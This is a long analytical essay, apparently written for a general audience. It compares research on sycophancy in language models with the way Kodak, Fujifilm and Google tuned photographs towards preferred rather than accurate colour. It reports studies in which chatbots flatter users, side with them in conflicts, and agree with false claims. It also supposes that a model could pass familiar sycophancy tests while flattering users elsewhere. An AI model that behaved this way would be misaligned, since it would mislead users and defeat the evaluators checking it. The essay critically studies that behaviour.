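To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 prompts and answers separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The majority found inappropriate agreement in 131 answers and none in the other 168. The grader matched them on 275, or 92 per cent. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that the majority had passed. The grader also matched the labels that five experts had agreed on for 92 of another 99 examples.

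The grader's errors were one-sided. It wrongly flagged 24 of the 168 acceptable answers, or one in seven, so if the true rate of inappropriate agreement is p, the measured rate will be p + (1 − p)/7. A true rate of 10 per cent would be measured as 23 per cent, and a true rate of 20 per cent as 31 per cent. Both measured rates are much too high, but the difference between them shrinks only from 10 points to about 8.6. The grader is therefore better for comparing two sets of answers than for estimating how common sycophancy is. Even a comparison can mislead if the grader wrongly flags one set more often than the other, perhaps because the answers in that set sound warmer.

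People do not agree perfectly about sycophancy either. The three Meta researchers' final labels matched in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the pair, but only after discussion. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, labelled 48 conversations independently and agreed 86 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.67. Researchers usually treat that as just enough for tentative conclusions.

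The results also depend on which model does the grading. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two more models grade the same 28,402 answers, any two of the three graders agreed on whether to flag an answer in only 71 to 78 per cent of cases. Their main grader flagged 42 per cent of the answers and the most lenient one 31 per cent. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation methods, warn that grading by language models adds uncertainty unless someone anchors it to human judgement or to the task itself.

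### Asking the same question with different opinions

Another method avoids labelling most claims. The researcher keeps the question the same and changes only the opinion the user expresses about it, much as the Eindhoven researchers changed only the chroma of a photograph.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. In some prompts the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and in others the user claimed to dislike it. The chatbots were more positive about texts the user liked and more negative about those the user disliked. The quality of a poem does not depend on whether the user likes it, so this consistent change in feedback must be a response to the user. On factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user suggested a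 wrong answer but admitted to being unsure.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method, from Perez and colleagues. The user gives a short autobiography that includes a political or philosophical view, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often the model picks the position that matches the user's view.

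Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 posts about real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had cleared the poster in each case. The researchers had a language model retell each story from the other person's side, then asked 11 chatbots for a verdict on each version. On average, the chatbots told both people they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of cases. The forum had clearly taken a side in these conflicts, although someone could sincerely believe that neither person was at fault.

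The weakness of all these tests is that a user's opinion can be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) point out in *BASIL* that a model may change its answer for rational reasons when a user supplies new information. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a 60 per cent chance and B 40 per cent. A user who is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time thinks it is B. The odds on B rise from 0.4/0.6 to (0.4/0.6) × (0.7/0.3), or about 1.56, which is a 61 per cent chance, so switching to B is sound reasoning. Switching just as readily for a user who is right only half the time would be sycophancy, because that user's opinion provides no evidence.

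### The origin of the claim about raters

These tests measure what models do. To find out what people reward, researchers have to study which answers people choose, as Sharma and colleagues also did. Their paper is the main source of the claim that human raters encourage sycophancy.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. Each feature received a value φ of +1 if it favoured answer A, −1 if it favoured B and 0 if it favoured neither. The researchers then fitted a weight α to every feature:

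P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + … + α23φ23)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, with the gap between the two rewards written as a sum of features. The strongest features each changed an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Together, the features predicted 71 per cent of the choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

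However, the formula uses the same weight for agreement with every kind of claim. That weight would be positive even if raters liked agreement only when the user was right and were indifferent to it otherwise. A separate weight for truthfulness does not solve this problem, because the formula has no term for agreement with a false claim.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply to each. One explained why the misconception was wrong, and the other argued for it as persuasively as possible. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, chose between the replies in each pair. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

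This was a severe test, since the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. It also did not quite measure a taste for flattery, because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Those who chose the false reply had probably been persuaded by it rather than pleased to hear their own opinion confirmed.

### Three collections of human choices

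Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the same question with validity labels. They used HH-RLHF again and added Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 conversations from each collection and kept those in which the user had made a claim.

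The table shows how often the answer people preferred was also the more agreeable one. The gap is the first column minus the third. The last column excludes ties.

| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap in points | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
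| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

People favoured the more agreeable answer, and the direction was the same with all three graders. The preference was modest in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and close to zero in Community Alignment. Its size differed between the first two only because HH-RLHF has fewer ties. When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59 per cent of the time in both collections.

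These totals mix warranted and unwarranted agreement. The next table separates some of the cases.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
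| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the claim is valid, a preference for agreement is also a preference for accuracy, so the positive gaps in the first two rows are no cause for concern. In HH-RLHF, these gaps are much larger than the gap for invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for invalid moral claims, which a good answer would have disputed, is the largest in the table.

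Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only groups of more than 100 pairs. If the group behind the +23.4 figure were barely larger than that, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The gap would still be clearly above zero, but the −2.3 in Community Alignment would be indistinguishable from no preference if its group were that small.

The effect is weaker when measured by the grader's flags for inappropriate agreement than by the scores. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer was flagged in 10.9 per cent of pairs and only the rejected answer in 8.8 per cent, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Voters reacted at least as strongly to being contradicted when they were right. In Chatbot Arena, inappropriate pushback was 4.1 points less common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Some of the apparent preference for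 agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of wrong corrections.

The gap also varied with whether the user seemed open to criticism. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 when the user seemed open to it. For invalid claims from open users it was −3.5, so those voters slightly preferred the answer that challenged them more. They had written the prompts themselves, and many who asked for criticism seem to have wanted it.

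ELEPHANT also compares preferred and rejected answers, and the differences are similarly small. In 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, Cheng and colleagues found that 38 per cent of preferred answers validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33 per cent of rejected ones. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem.

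### What the rater was asked to do

HH-RLHF instructed its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's voters compared answers to requests they had written themselves. Community Alignment recruited annotators in several countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about which answer reflects good values.

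The Eindhoven experiments make this plausible, since a change of question alone was enough to move the peak of people's ratings.

But people were also judging different things in the three collections. About 37 per cent of the Community Alignment conversations included claims about the user's own character or abilities, compared with 13 per cent in HH-RLHF and 10 per cent in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement, and its two answers usually came from different models. The average in Community Alignment was low, but there were exceptions, such as its annotators in the United States, who favoured the more agreeable answer to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points. That figure comes from 375 pairs but only about 125 choices, because each choice among four answers produces three pairs.

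The rater's role is therefore a reasonable explanation, but these data cannot confirm it. A proper test would use one set of answers and change only the instructions. It would ask some raters to choose the reply they would like to receive, others the reply they would give to a friend, and others the more accurate reply. It could also usefully compare people who wrote the prompt with people who did not, since only the writers have an opinion of their own at stake.

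### Votes from a paid public

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for researchers and AI developers, runs HUMAINE, a large continuing study of preferences. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and compares them on four qualities and overall. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes an early round with 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, recruited to cover different ages, ethnic groups and political affiliations. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) analyses 50,769 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models.

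A language model scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy, length and how far the answers achieved what the person wanted, the last of which Prolific uses as its measure of substance. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Most votes seem to fall into neither group, however. Prolific puts the share of votes decided on surface qualities at between 6.6 and about 9 per cent, so the wins on substance would make up only some 15 to 17 per cent.

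An odds ratio measures the effect of sycophancy alone. An answer's odds of winning are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the number by which these odds are multiplied when the amount by which the answer exceeds its rival on a feature increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The percentages in the table show the effect of this increase on a contest that would otherwise be even.

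| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Chance of winning | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures treat all the votes as one collection. The within-model figures adjust for the fact that some models are better than others and win more often whatever the features of a particular answer. For sycophancy, this adjustment lowers the odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.15), which removes about 60 per cent of the pooled effect on a logarithmic scale.

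Pooling can create an apparent effect where none exists. In an invented example, a strong model beats a weak one in 70 per cent of contests, whether or not its answer is the more flattering one, and it writes the more flattering answer in 80 per cent of them. The more flattering answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of the time, but only because it usually comes from the better model. Within this match-up, the true odds ratio for flattery is 1.

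Prolific instead attributes the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this doesn't fit the numbers. If the weak model in the example wrote the more flattering answer 80 per cent of the time, that answer would win only 38 per cent of contests, and pooling would make flattery look like a disadvantage. For pooling to inflate the effect, the models that win more for other reasons must also tend to score higher on sycophancy. The within-model estimate doesn't depend on which explanation is right, and is the better guide to how people respond to flattery itself.

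Another reason for caution is that Prolific sells human judgements, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people judge well. A language model produced the scores for both substance and sycophancy, which makes them uncertain. Substance in this study also means achieving what the person wanted, which differs from being correct, so a persuasive false answer could score well. Participants slightly disfavoured answers whose confidence matched the evidence (odds ratio 0.91), which is a bad sign for accuracy.

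Asking people directly about accuracy may not help much. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports that, in the early round, people called a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 per cent when choosing an overall winner. Prolific also found that a single underlying judgement accounts for 65 per cent of the variation across the five HUMAINE ratings. This overlap is a good reason to collect ratings in separate sessions, as colour researchers such as Kuijsters and colleagues did for quality and naturalness.

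Even so, in about 17 per cent of votes, participants chose one model overall but rated the other higher on at least one quality. They could notice a fault in an answer and still choose it, like the viewers who preferred a photograph that was slightly too colourful to look natural.

### How users rate a model that takes their side

In most of these votes, the answers differ in many ways. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead controlled whether the model took the user's side.

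In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. Each read a single reply that either agreed with the forum's judgement or contradicted it. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

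In both experiments, people rated the replies that took their side about 9 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the model 6 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* has three experiments with 2,405 participants.

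People showed little sign of noticing the flattery. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot. Like naturalness ratings, these descriptions show only how an output seems to people.

The size of the preference is harder to interpret because the live experiment compared support with condemnation, and the researchers had deliberately chosen disputes in which either side might have a point. A chatbot that always condemned the user was probably no more accurate than one that always approved. This is like asking viewers to choose between a vivid print and a faded one. Their choice shows which of the two they prefer, but they might like a print in between best. A fair-minded reply that credited the user where possible and disagreed where necessary might have scored higher than both.

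### A small average preference with large exceptions

The preferences for agreement and for strong colours are both small on average. Cao and colleagues found that people liked colours about 5 per cent stronger than the ones they called natural. In the HUMAINE votes, a typical difference in sycophancy raised the more sycophantic side's chance of winning from 50 to 53 per cent. Cao's white British group did not share the preference for stronger colours, and some groups of choices in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable answer.

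The units are not comparable, though, because a chroma ratio of 1.05 describes how far a colour has moved, while a 53 per cent chance of winning describes how often people choose one answer over another. The second figure doesn't show how much agreement people would like. Finding that out would take a graded series of replies like the one in the previous section.

Preferences also depend on the subject in both fields. In the 1974 prints, people wanted a stronger sky but not stronger grass. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral claims. The behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude also varied by subject. In a company analysis quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about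 spirituality. These figures measure what Claude did, not necessarily what users wanted, and they do not show how much of the sycophancy came from preference tuning. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before that stage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when a model had a profile of the user.

An evaluator who reports only an average can easily miss this kind of problem. If raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in one conversation out of twenty and had no preference in the rest, the overall gap would be only about 1.2 points, smaller than the gap in Community Alignment. Yet the conversations where raters favoured agreement might be the ones in which people most needed someone to disagree with them.

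## How film and camera makers built preferred colour into their products

A film that strengthens every colour equally can please people on average but still make faces look worse. Buhr, Rahill and colleagues (1996), in *Color image reproduction of scenes with color enhancement and preferential tone mapping*, explain that films designed for stronger colour often made skin too colourful as well, and that viewers then judged the prints worse than less colourful ones. The researchers wanted to strengthen the other colours while keeping skin within specified numerical limits.

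One source is a Kodak patent. Inventors have to describe a patented method in enough detail for others to repeat it, so a patent is a better guide to designers' aims than an advertisement. It is less reliable as evidence that the method worked, because the inventors choose which tests to mention.

### Limits for a pleasing print

The limits refer to the Macbeth Color Checker, a card of 24 painted squares that photographers use as a standard test subject. Six squares are strong colours: blue, green, red, yellow, magenta and cyan. Two others imitate light and dark skin. An engineer photographs the card, makes a print and calculates the chroma ratio of each square. A print on paper meets the colour rule if the ratio is above 1 for at least one strong colour and is either between 0.8 and 1.4 for light skin or between 1.0 and 1.8 for dark skin.

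The light skin square has an a* of 16.7 and a b* of 17.2, which gives a chroma of 24.0, so the limits allow a chroma from 19.2 to 33.6 in the print. A printed square with an a* of 20 and a b* of 22 has a chroma of 29.7 and a ratio of 1.24, which is well within the range. With an a* of 25 and a b* of 27, the ratio is 1.53 and the skin colour is too strong. According to Buhr and colleagues, people like prints best when neither kind of skin has a ratio below 1, so even the protected colours are at least as strong as in life.

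Buhr and colleagues lower all the limits for other ways of viewing a picture, dividing them by 1.1 for a screen in a lit room and by 1.3 for a picture projected in the dark. A projected slide can therefore meet the rule for strong colours with a ratio of 0.8, even though those colours measure weaker than in the scene.

The patent also includes a rule for contrast in terms of density, the negative logarithm of the share of light a surface reflects. A surface that reflects 10 per cent has a density of 1, and one that reflects 1 per cent has a density of 2. If a print copied the scene's densities exactly, a graph of print density against scene density would have a slope of 1 everywhere. Conventional film and paper gave an S-shaped curve instead, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, which made mid-tones harsh and squeezed detail in highlights and shadows.

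Buhr and colleagues specify a straighter curve. For paper prints of surfaces that reflect between 25 and about 3.5 per cent of the light, the slope must be above 1 and below 1 + 0.35 × the scene density. At a density of 1, that allows a slope between 1 and 1.35. They also limit how much the slope can vary over this range. The print has more contrast than the scene, but the contrast is more even than on ordinary photographic paper.

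### The evidence in the 1996 patent

Nine hundred people ranked prints of different scenes by quality. On average, they placed prints with both the new contrast and the stronger colour three quarters of a "quality category" above conventional prints. Buhr and colleagues do not say how wide a category is, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

Prints with both the new contrast and stronger colour also beat prints with only the new contrast by three quarters of a category, which suggests that the new contrast alone barely helped. In separate polls, people disliked extra saturation on conventional paper, so stronger colour seems to have helped only alongside the new contrast. Someone who tested each change separately might have rejected both.

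The evidence for the skin limits is weaker. Buhr and colleagues describe pairs of prints, one with a model's skin in the middle of the range and the other with it below the lower limit. They report a "distinct preference" for the first but give no numbers. They describe no test of the upper limits of 1.4 and 1.8, although they had set out to correct excessive colour in faces. They also describe the print comparisons in the present tense, which American patent drafters often use for experiments that nobody has carried out.

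Buhr and colleagues foresaw that a digital printer could evade their measurement by leaving the exact colours of the test squares alone and strengthening the colours next to them. A print of the test card would then show little or no enhancement, even though ordinary photographs had plenty. Buhr and colleagues extended their patent to cover such designs because rivals might use them to avoid it. A maker could also use this method to make a product appear accurate. Similarly, a language model could behave well on a familiar test of sycophancy and flatter users everywhere else.

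### Accurate first, pleasing second

Buhr and Topfer, whose definition of preferred reproduction appeared in the first section, filed a more elaborate design in 2000. It starts with an estimate of the scene's real colours, then changes them to suit viewers.

The estimate is needed because film does not respond to light as the eye does, and because its dyes and layers affect one another. To correct for this, Kodak photographed about 400 known test colours and scanned the film, so that engineers could work out how to convert scanner readings back to the light that had reached the film. Another program then corrects for exposure and the colour of the lighting, which are not normally measured. Buhr and Topfer admit that such programs never get the balance exactly right. They accept a program if it brings the greys in 95 per cent of pictures within 5 units of the target in both chroma and lightness.

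They also set limits for the film or camera. Across the test card, the colour difference between the real colours and the estimate should average no more than 4 and always stay below 12, and both skin squares should be below 4. (The formal claims are slightly looser, with an average below 5 and a maximum of 5 for skin.) A consumer film that they tested had an average error of 2.6, a maximum of 8, and a maximum of 3.9 for skin.

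The preference step then changes hue in up to four main regions of colour. Buhr and Topfer distinguish between shifting a region, which moves all its hues in the same direction, and moving it towards a chosen hue, which brings the hues on both sides closer to that hue.

| Region | Shift all the hues | Or move the hues towards |
|---|---|---|
| Foliage | Up to 15° towards blue-green | A hue angle between 115° and 135° |
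| Blue sky | Up to 15° towards purple | A hue angle between 250° and 267° |
| Yellow | Up to 10° towards orange | – |
| Skin | – | A hue angle between 40° and 50° |

The changes have to be consistent and smooth, terms Buhr and Topfer define in the claims of the American patent, granted in 2004. A change is consistent if more than 80 per cent of the colours in the region behave as intended, and smooth if the size of the hue shift varies continuously and falls below half a degree at the edge of the region. Without the smoothness rule, a face whose colours shaded gradually from one region into another could show a line where the treatment changed.

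For most colours outside these regions, they found that viewers prefer the accurate hue. Older film systems made large hue errors, some of which turned a strong green into what people would call yellow. Much of the new design's work on hue therefore brought pictures closer to the scene, and only a few colours moved away from it on purpose.

Some of the deliberate changes are not really about taste either. Yellow moves towards orange only in the version for a system with variable processing. The shift keeps colours away from ones that viewers find objectionable, presumably greenish yellows, when chemicals or colour balance go slightly wrong. A perfectly controlled system would not need this safety margin.

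### Four colours through the preference step

Buhr and Topfer give a full set of values for one system. The system multiplies chroma by 1.25 for skin colours, 1.2 for colours close to grey and 1.4 for most other colours. It moves foliage to a hue angle of 125°, sky to 256° and skin to 47°. The table shows the effect of these settings on four squares of the test card. Its colour differences exclude changes in lightness, which the system handles separately.

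| | Chroma in scene | Chroma in print | Hue angle in scene | Hue angle in print | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 24.0 | 30.0 | 45.9° | 47° | 6.0 |
| Dark skin | 21.1 | 26.4 | 46.6° | 47° | 5.3 |
| Blue sky | 22.8 | 31.9 | 256.8° | 256° | 9.1 |
| Foliage | 25.9 | 36.3 | 121.6° | 125° | 10.5 |

The foliage square, for example, has an a* of −13.6 and a b* of 22.1. Multiplying its chroma by 1.4 gives 36.3, which at a hue angle of 125° is an a* of −20.8 and a b* of 29.7. The print therefore differs from the square by about −7.2 in a* and 7.7 in b*, a colour difference of 10.5 that comes almost entirely from chroma.

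The estimate therefore has to be good. An average error of 2.6 is small beside a planned change of 10.5, so the result will be close to what the designer intended. An error of 12 would be larger than the planned change. If the film had already recorded leaves as too blue and too strong, the preference step would exaggerate those qualities further and produce a colour the designer had not intended.

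The values also show which research the designers followed. The foliage square becomes slightly bluer, closer to the grass people remembered than to the grass they preferred in prints. Skin becomes slightly yellower, as in most of the early work on Caucasian faces. The sky square hardly changes hue, but the colours around it move closer to it.

Drawing colours together makes different objects harder to tell apart, and an average colour difference does not measure this loss. A dry, yellowish plant and a lush, bluish one can look more alike in print than they did in the garden. Each print may please its owner, but someone comparing the two plants would learn less from the prints than from the colour estimate used to make them.

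### What the designers admitted

In a paired comparison, viewers preferred 80 per cent of the new images to images from an existing film and paper system. Buhr and Topfer do not give the number of viewers or pictures. More importantly, the new prints had more accurate hues as well as preferred colours, so some of the 80 per cent may reflect accuracy. A test of the preference step would have compared prints made with and without it, using the same accurate estimate and the same correction for viewing conditions.

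They acknowledge that the studies behind their targets often contradict one another about the best positions for remembered colours, and that preferences can change as new systems make stronger colours possible. They also found that some customers generally wanted less contrast or colour and others more, and suggest that adjusting the settings for each customer would satisfy people better than any single set.

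This uncertainty makes it useful to keep the two steps apart. If tastes change, the designer can alter the preference step and leave the estimate alone. In a second example, Buhr and Topfer replace the film with a digital camera and use the same colour preferences. Buhr and colleagues had already recommended in 1996 that a laboratory should store the original capture and apply the pleasing changes afterwards, because this leaves the most freedom. (Raw files, which a later section discusses, give photographers a similar freedom.)

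To save time, Buhr and Topfer allow both steps to be combined into a single table that converts scanner readings directly into printer settings. The designer still knows which part of the table corrects the film and which part pleases the customer, but the customer can't tell this from the print alone.

### Two strongly coloured films

Kodak Ektachrome 100D, a film for cinema and television cameras, came out in December 1999. *The Technology of Enhanced Color Saturation* (2000), a conference paper abstract, says the film came from research in which customers saw value in a highly saturated film. In an expanded version with the same title, Kodak engineer Long (2001) explains how the film produces strong colours while keeping skin and greys accurate.

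Colour film has separate layers for red, green and blue light, but they do not separate the colours perfectly. Some green light also exposes the red and blue layers, and the resulting mixture of dyes makes a pure green look weaker. Kodak added filters that stop blue light from reaching the green and red layers and green light from reaching the red one. It also added a top layer that releases halide during development. The halide holds back development in the other layers, which counteracts some of the unwanted exposure. Long credits this new layer with most of the improvement.

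Film chemistry therefore captured and strengthened the colours at the same time, without first producing an accurate estimate of them. It is also unclear how much of the added strength was exaggeration, because removing contamination restores colour that the film would otherwise have lost. Long compares the range of colours with that of other Kodak films, not with real scenes, so the comparison cannot show whether the colours became more lifelike or stronger than in life. The article also gives no measured error for skin to support the claim of accuracy.

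Fujifilm was more open about exaggeration in its slide film Velvia, which became popular with landscape photographers in the 1990s. In *The World of Film Simulation episode 3* (2015), the company says it designed Velvia around "Memorized Color", which it describes as both how photographers remember a scene and what viewers expect to see. It concedes that this colour is "a bit far from the truth" but argues that it is the right answer in people's minds. The Japanese word for photography combines the characters for "copy" and "truth", which Fujifilm considers the wrong description of a medium for communicating emotion.

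The company used feedback from its printing business to choose two key colours, sky blue and grass green. It made the blue more memorable by adding a little magenta. It also recognised that too much editing takes a picture away from the remembered colour as well as the real one.

That recipe is hard to reconcile with the research on memory. Bartleson's observers remembered the sky as closer to cyan, but adding magenta moves blue the other way, towards purple. Kodak's rule shifts sky in the same direction as Fujifilm's recipe. The magenta may only have cancelled a greenish cast in the film, and Fujifilm gives no measurements that would settle this. But "Memorized Color" could also be a name for what customers liked, with memory added later as an explanation.

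### From one look to a menu

Digital cameras can apply several looks to the same capture. Fujifilm introduced its Film Simulations in 2004 and now offers about twenty, including black and white. Imaging Resource's *The ultimate guide to Fuji’s Film Simulations* (2020) describes one called Astia, which strengthens greens more than skin tones, and dark greens more than light ones. It also changes the hue of oranges and sky blues, but only the saturation of bright reds. Like the Kodak designs, Astia adjusts different colours in different ways and is gentler on skin tones.

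Fujifilm cameras apply a film simulation called Provia to ordinary JPEG files by default, according to the retailer B&H's *Your Guide to FUJIFILM Film Simulations*. Fujifilm's Indian branch says in *Film Simulation* that Provia uses memory colours to recreate "emotional reality rather than just clinical data". The standard setting is therefore also a preferred rendering, although a user might reasonably take it for the neutral one.

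Makers also describe some changes as repairs. Fujifilm's *The ‘Look’ That Wins Your Heart* presents an effect for blue skies and seas, which often turn white in photographs because of the direction of the light and the clarity of the air. The effect "brings back" the lost blue, on the grounds that a photograph taken outdoors on a sunny day should look blue. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the effect restored the blue the photographer saw or replaced a pale, hazy sky with the one people expect on a sunny day.

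Phone makers have recently begun to offer similar choices. In August 2026, Google's *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch* announced Camera Looks, which lets users replace the phone's usual rendering with one called Natural, Shadows or Vanilla. Google says its original look is widely loved but "everyone has their own preferences". Android Authority's *Pixel 11 takes on iPhone's Photographic Styles with Camera Looks* (2026) adds that users can adjust each look and save the result as their default. Buhr and Topfer had proposed similar individual settings a quarter of a century earlier.

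Android Authority links the change to growing complaints that phones process pictures too heavily. It offers no survey, but the complaints fit the Kodak designers' view that preferences change with the equipment. Phones usually combine several frames into one picture, which keeps detail in both bright and dark areas. For some of the new looks, Google merges fewer frames to give what it calls a minimally processed feel. That feel is an impression, much like a rating of naturalness, and a picture merged from more frames might match the scene better.

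### Whose skin the makers checked

For decades, photo laboratories used white faces as their standard. 99% Invisible's radio documentary *Shirley Cards* describes how Kodak made a reference card in the 1950s with colour swatches and a picture of Shirley Page, a white woman who worked for the company. Kodak sent the card to laboratories with negatives of the same picture. Technicians printed the negative, adjusted the machine until the colours looked right, and then used those settings for customers' films, hundreds of rolls a day.

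Other women later replaced Page, but people still called the card "the Shirley". The early models were all white, and NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin Tone Standard* (2014) reports that the cards often carried the word "normal". The media scholar Lorna Roth told 99% Invisible that whiteness was so much the norm that it was invisible. A technician could follow the procedure perfectly and still make a bad print of a darker-skinned customer, because nothing on the card would reveal the fault.

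The card was only part of the problem. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, traces the poor rendering of darker skin to a bias towards light skin in film emulsions and later in the design of digital cameras. *A Matter of Skin* (Revista ZUM, 2016) describes an industrial machinery dealer who bought a Kodak processing laboratory in the 1990s. However he calibrated it, darker skin came out muddy, ashen or almost black. This is a single anecdote, but if recalibration didn't help, the card was not the only cause.

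Contrast explains part of the difficulty. The light skin square on the Macbeth card reflects about 36 per cent of the light and the dark skin square about 10 per cent. If two people with skin like these stand side by side, and half of each face is in shade and gets a quarter as much light as the other half, the shaded half of the lighter face is as bright as a fully lit surface that reflects 9 per cent, and that of the darker face as bright as one that reflects 2.4 per cent. A conventional film curve flattens in the shadows, so the darker face loses detail first. In Priceonomics, the photographer Adam Broomberg describes the extreme case, in which the film was exposed for a white child and only the eyes and teeth of the Black child beside them were visible.

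Roth argues, in a passage that Priceonomics quotes, that despite the physical difficulty, designers could have made emulsions more sensitive to yellow, brown and reddish skin from the start if they had recognised the need. Sarah Lewis of Harvard University writes that Kodak began to correct the bias only after complaints from chocolate and furniture companies in the 1960s and 1970s. Chocolate makers could not get the right browns in their advertisements, and furniture makers could not show the differences between woods. Parents had complained earlier about graduation photographs. Much of this account rests on Roth's research with former Kodak staff, but it suggests that Kodak could improve browns once commercial customers asked.

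In the mid-1990s Kodak produced a reference card with three women, one Black, one white and one Asian. Lewis notes that not everyone adopted the newer cards, because digital photography was already spreading. The 1996 patent, from the same period, also mixes progress with old habits. It gives dark skin its own square and range, but its main claim requires a design to get only one of the two skin squares right, though a narrower claim requires both. In the test procedure, the engineer adjusts the print until the light skin square has its original hue, but there is no such step for dark skin.

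Two squares are also a small sample of human skin. On the card, their hue angles differ by less than a degree, so a single target of 47° suits both. That target may not suit everyone's taste, because viewers in India and China preferred redder skin.

Google says that the makers of camera sensors, processing software and editing tools kept using data with light skin as the baseline. Google began looking for remedies in 2020. In 2021 it expanded the work, which it calls Real Tone, to exposure, colour, tone, face detection and retouching. It trained its cameras on more images of people of colour and consulted photographers, cinematographers and colourists.

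The stated aim of Real Tone is fidelity. Google promises that people with darker skin will appear neither darker nor brighter, "but exactly as they really are". However, Google's *Capture Stunning 50MP High-Res Portraits on Pixel 10 Pro* puts Real Tone under a heading about AI that makes everyone "look their best". Someone could test the first promise by measuring a face and its picture under the same light, but the second depends on what people like. Experts who judge portraits by eye may serve either aim, so their approval does not show which one the camera has met.

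### What carries over to language models

The makers allowed the largest departures where viewers were least likely to object. In the worked example, foliage moves by 10.5 units and light skin by 6. Most people know what a healthy face looks like, and errors in its hue bother them, but few can tell whether an unfamiliar hedge was as green as it appears in a photograph. This is a sensible way to sell photographs, because the main risk is a disappointed customer.

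This rule would work poorly for a chatbot, because it would make answers accurate on facts that users know well and unreliable on those they can't check, such as the right dose of an unfamiliar medicine. The developer would need to set the strictest limits where errors do the most harm, whether or not users would notice them. The history of the Shirley card also shows the risk of relying on complaints to find errors. Parents noticed the fault in their children's photographs, but Kodak acted when companies with advertising budgets complained.

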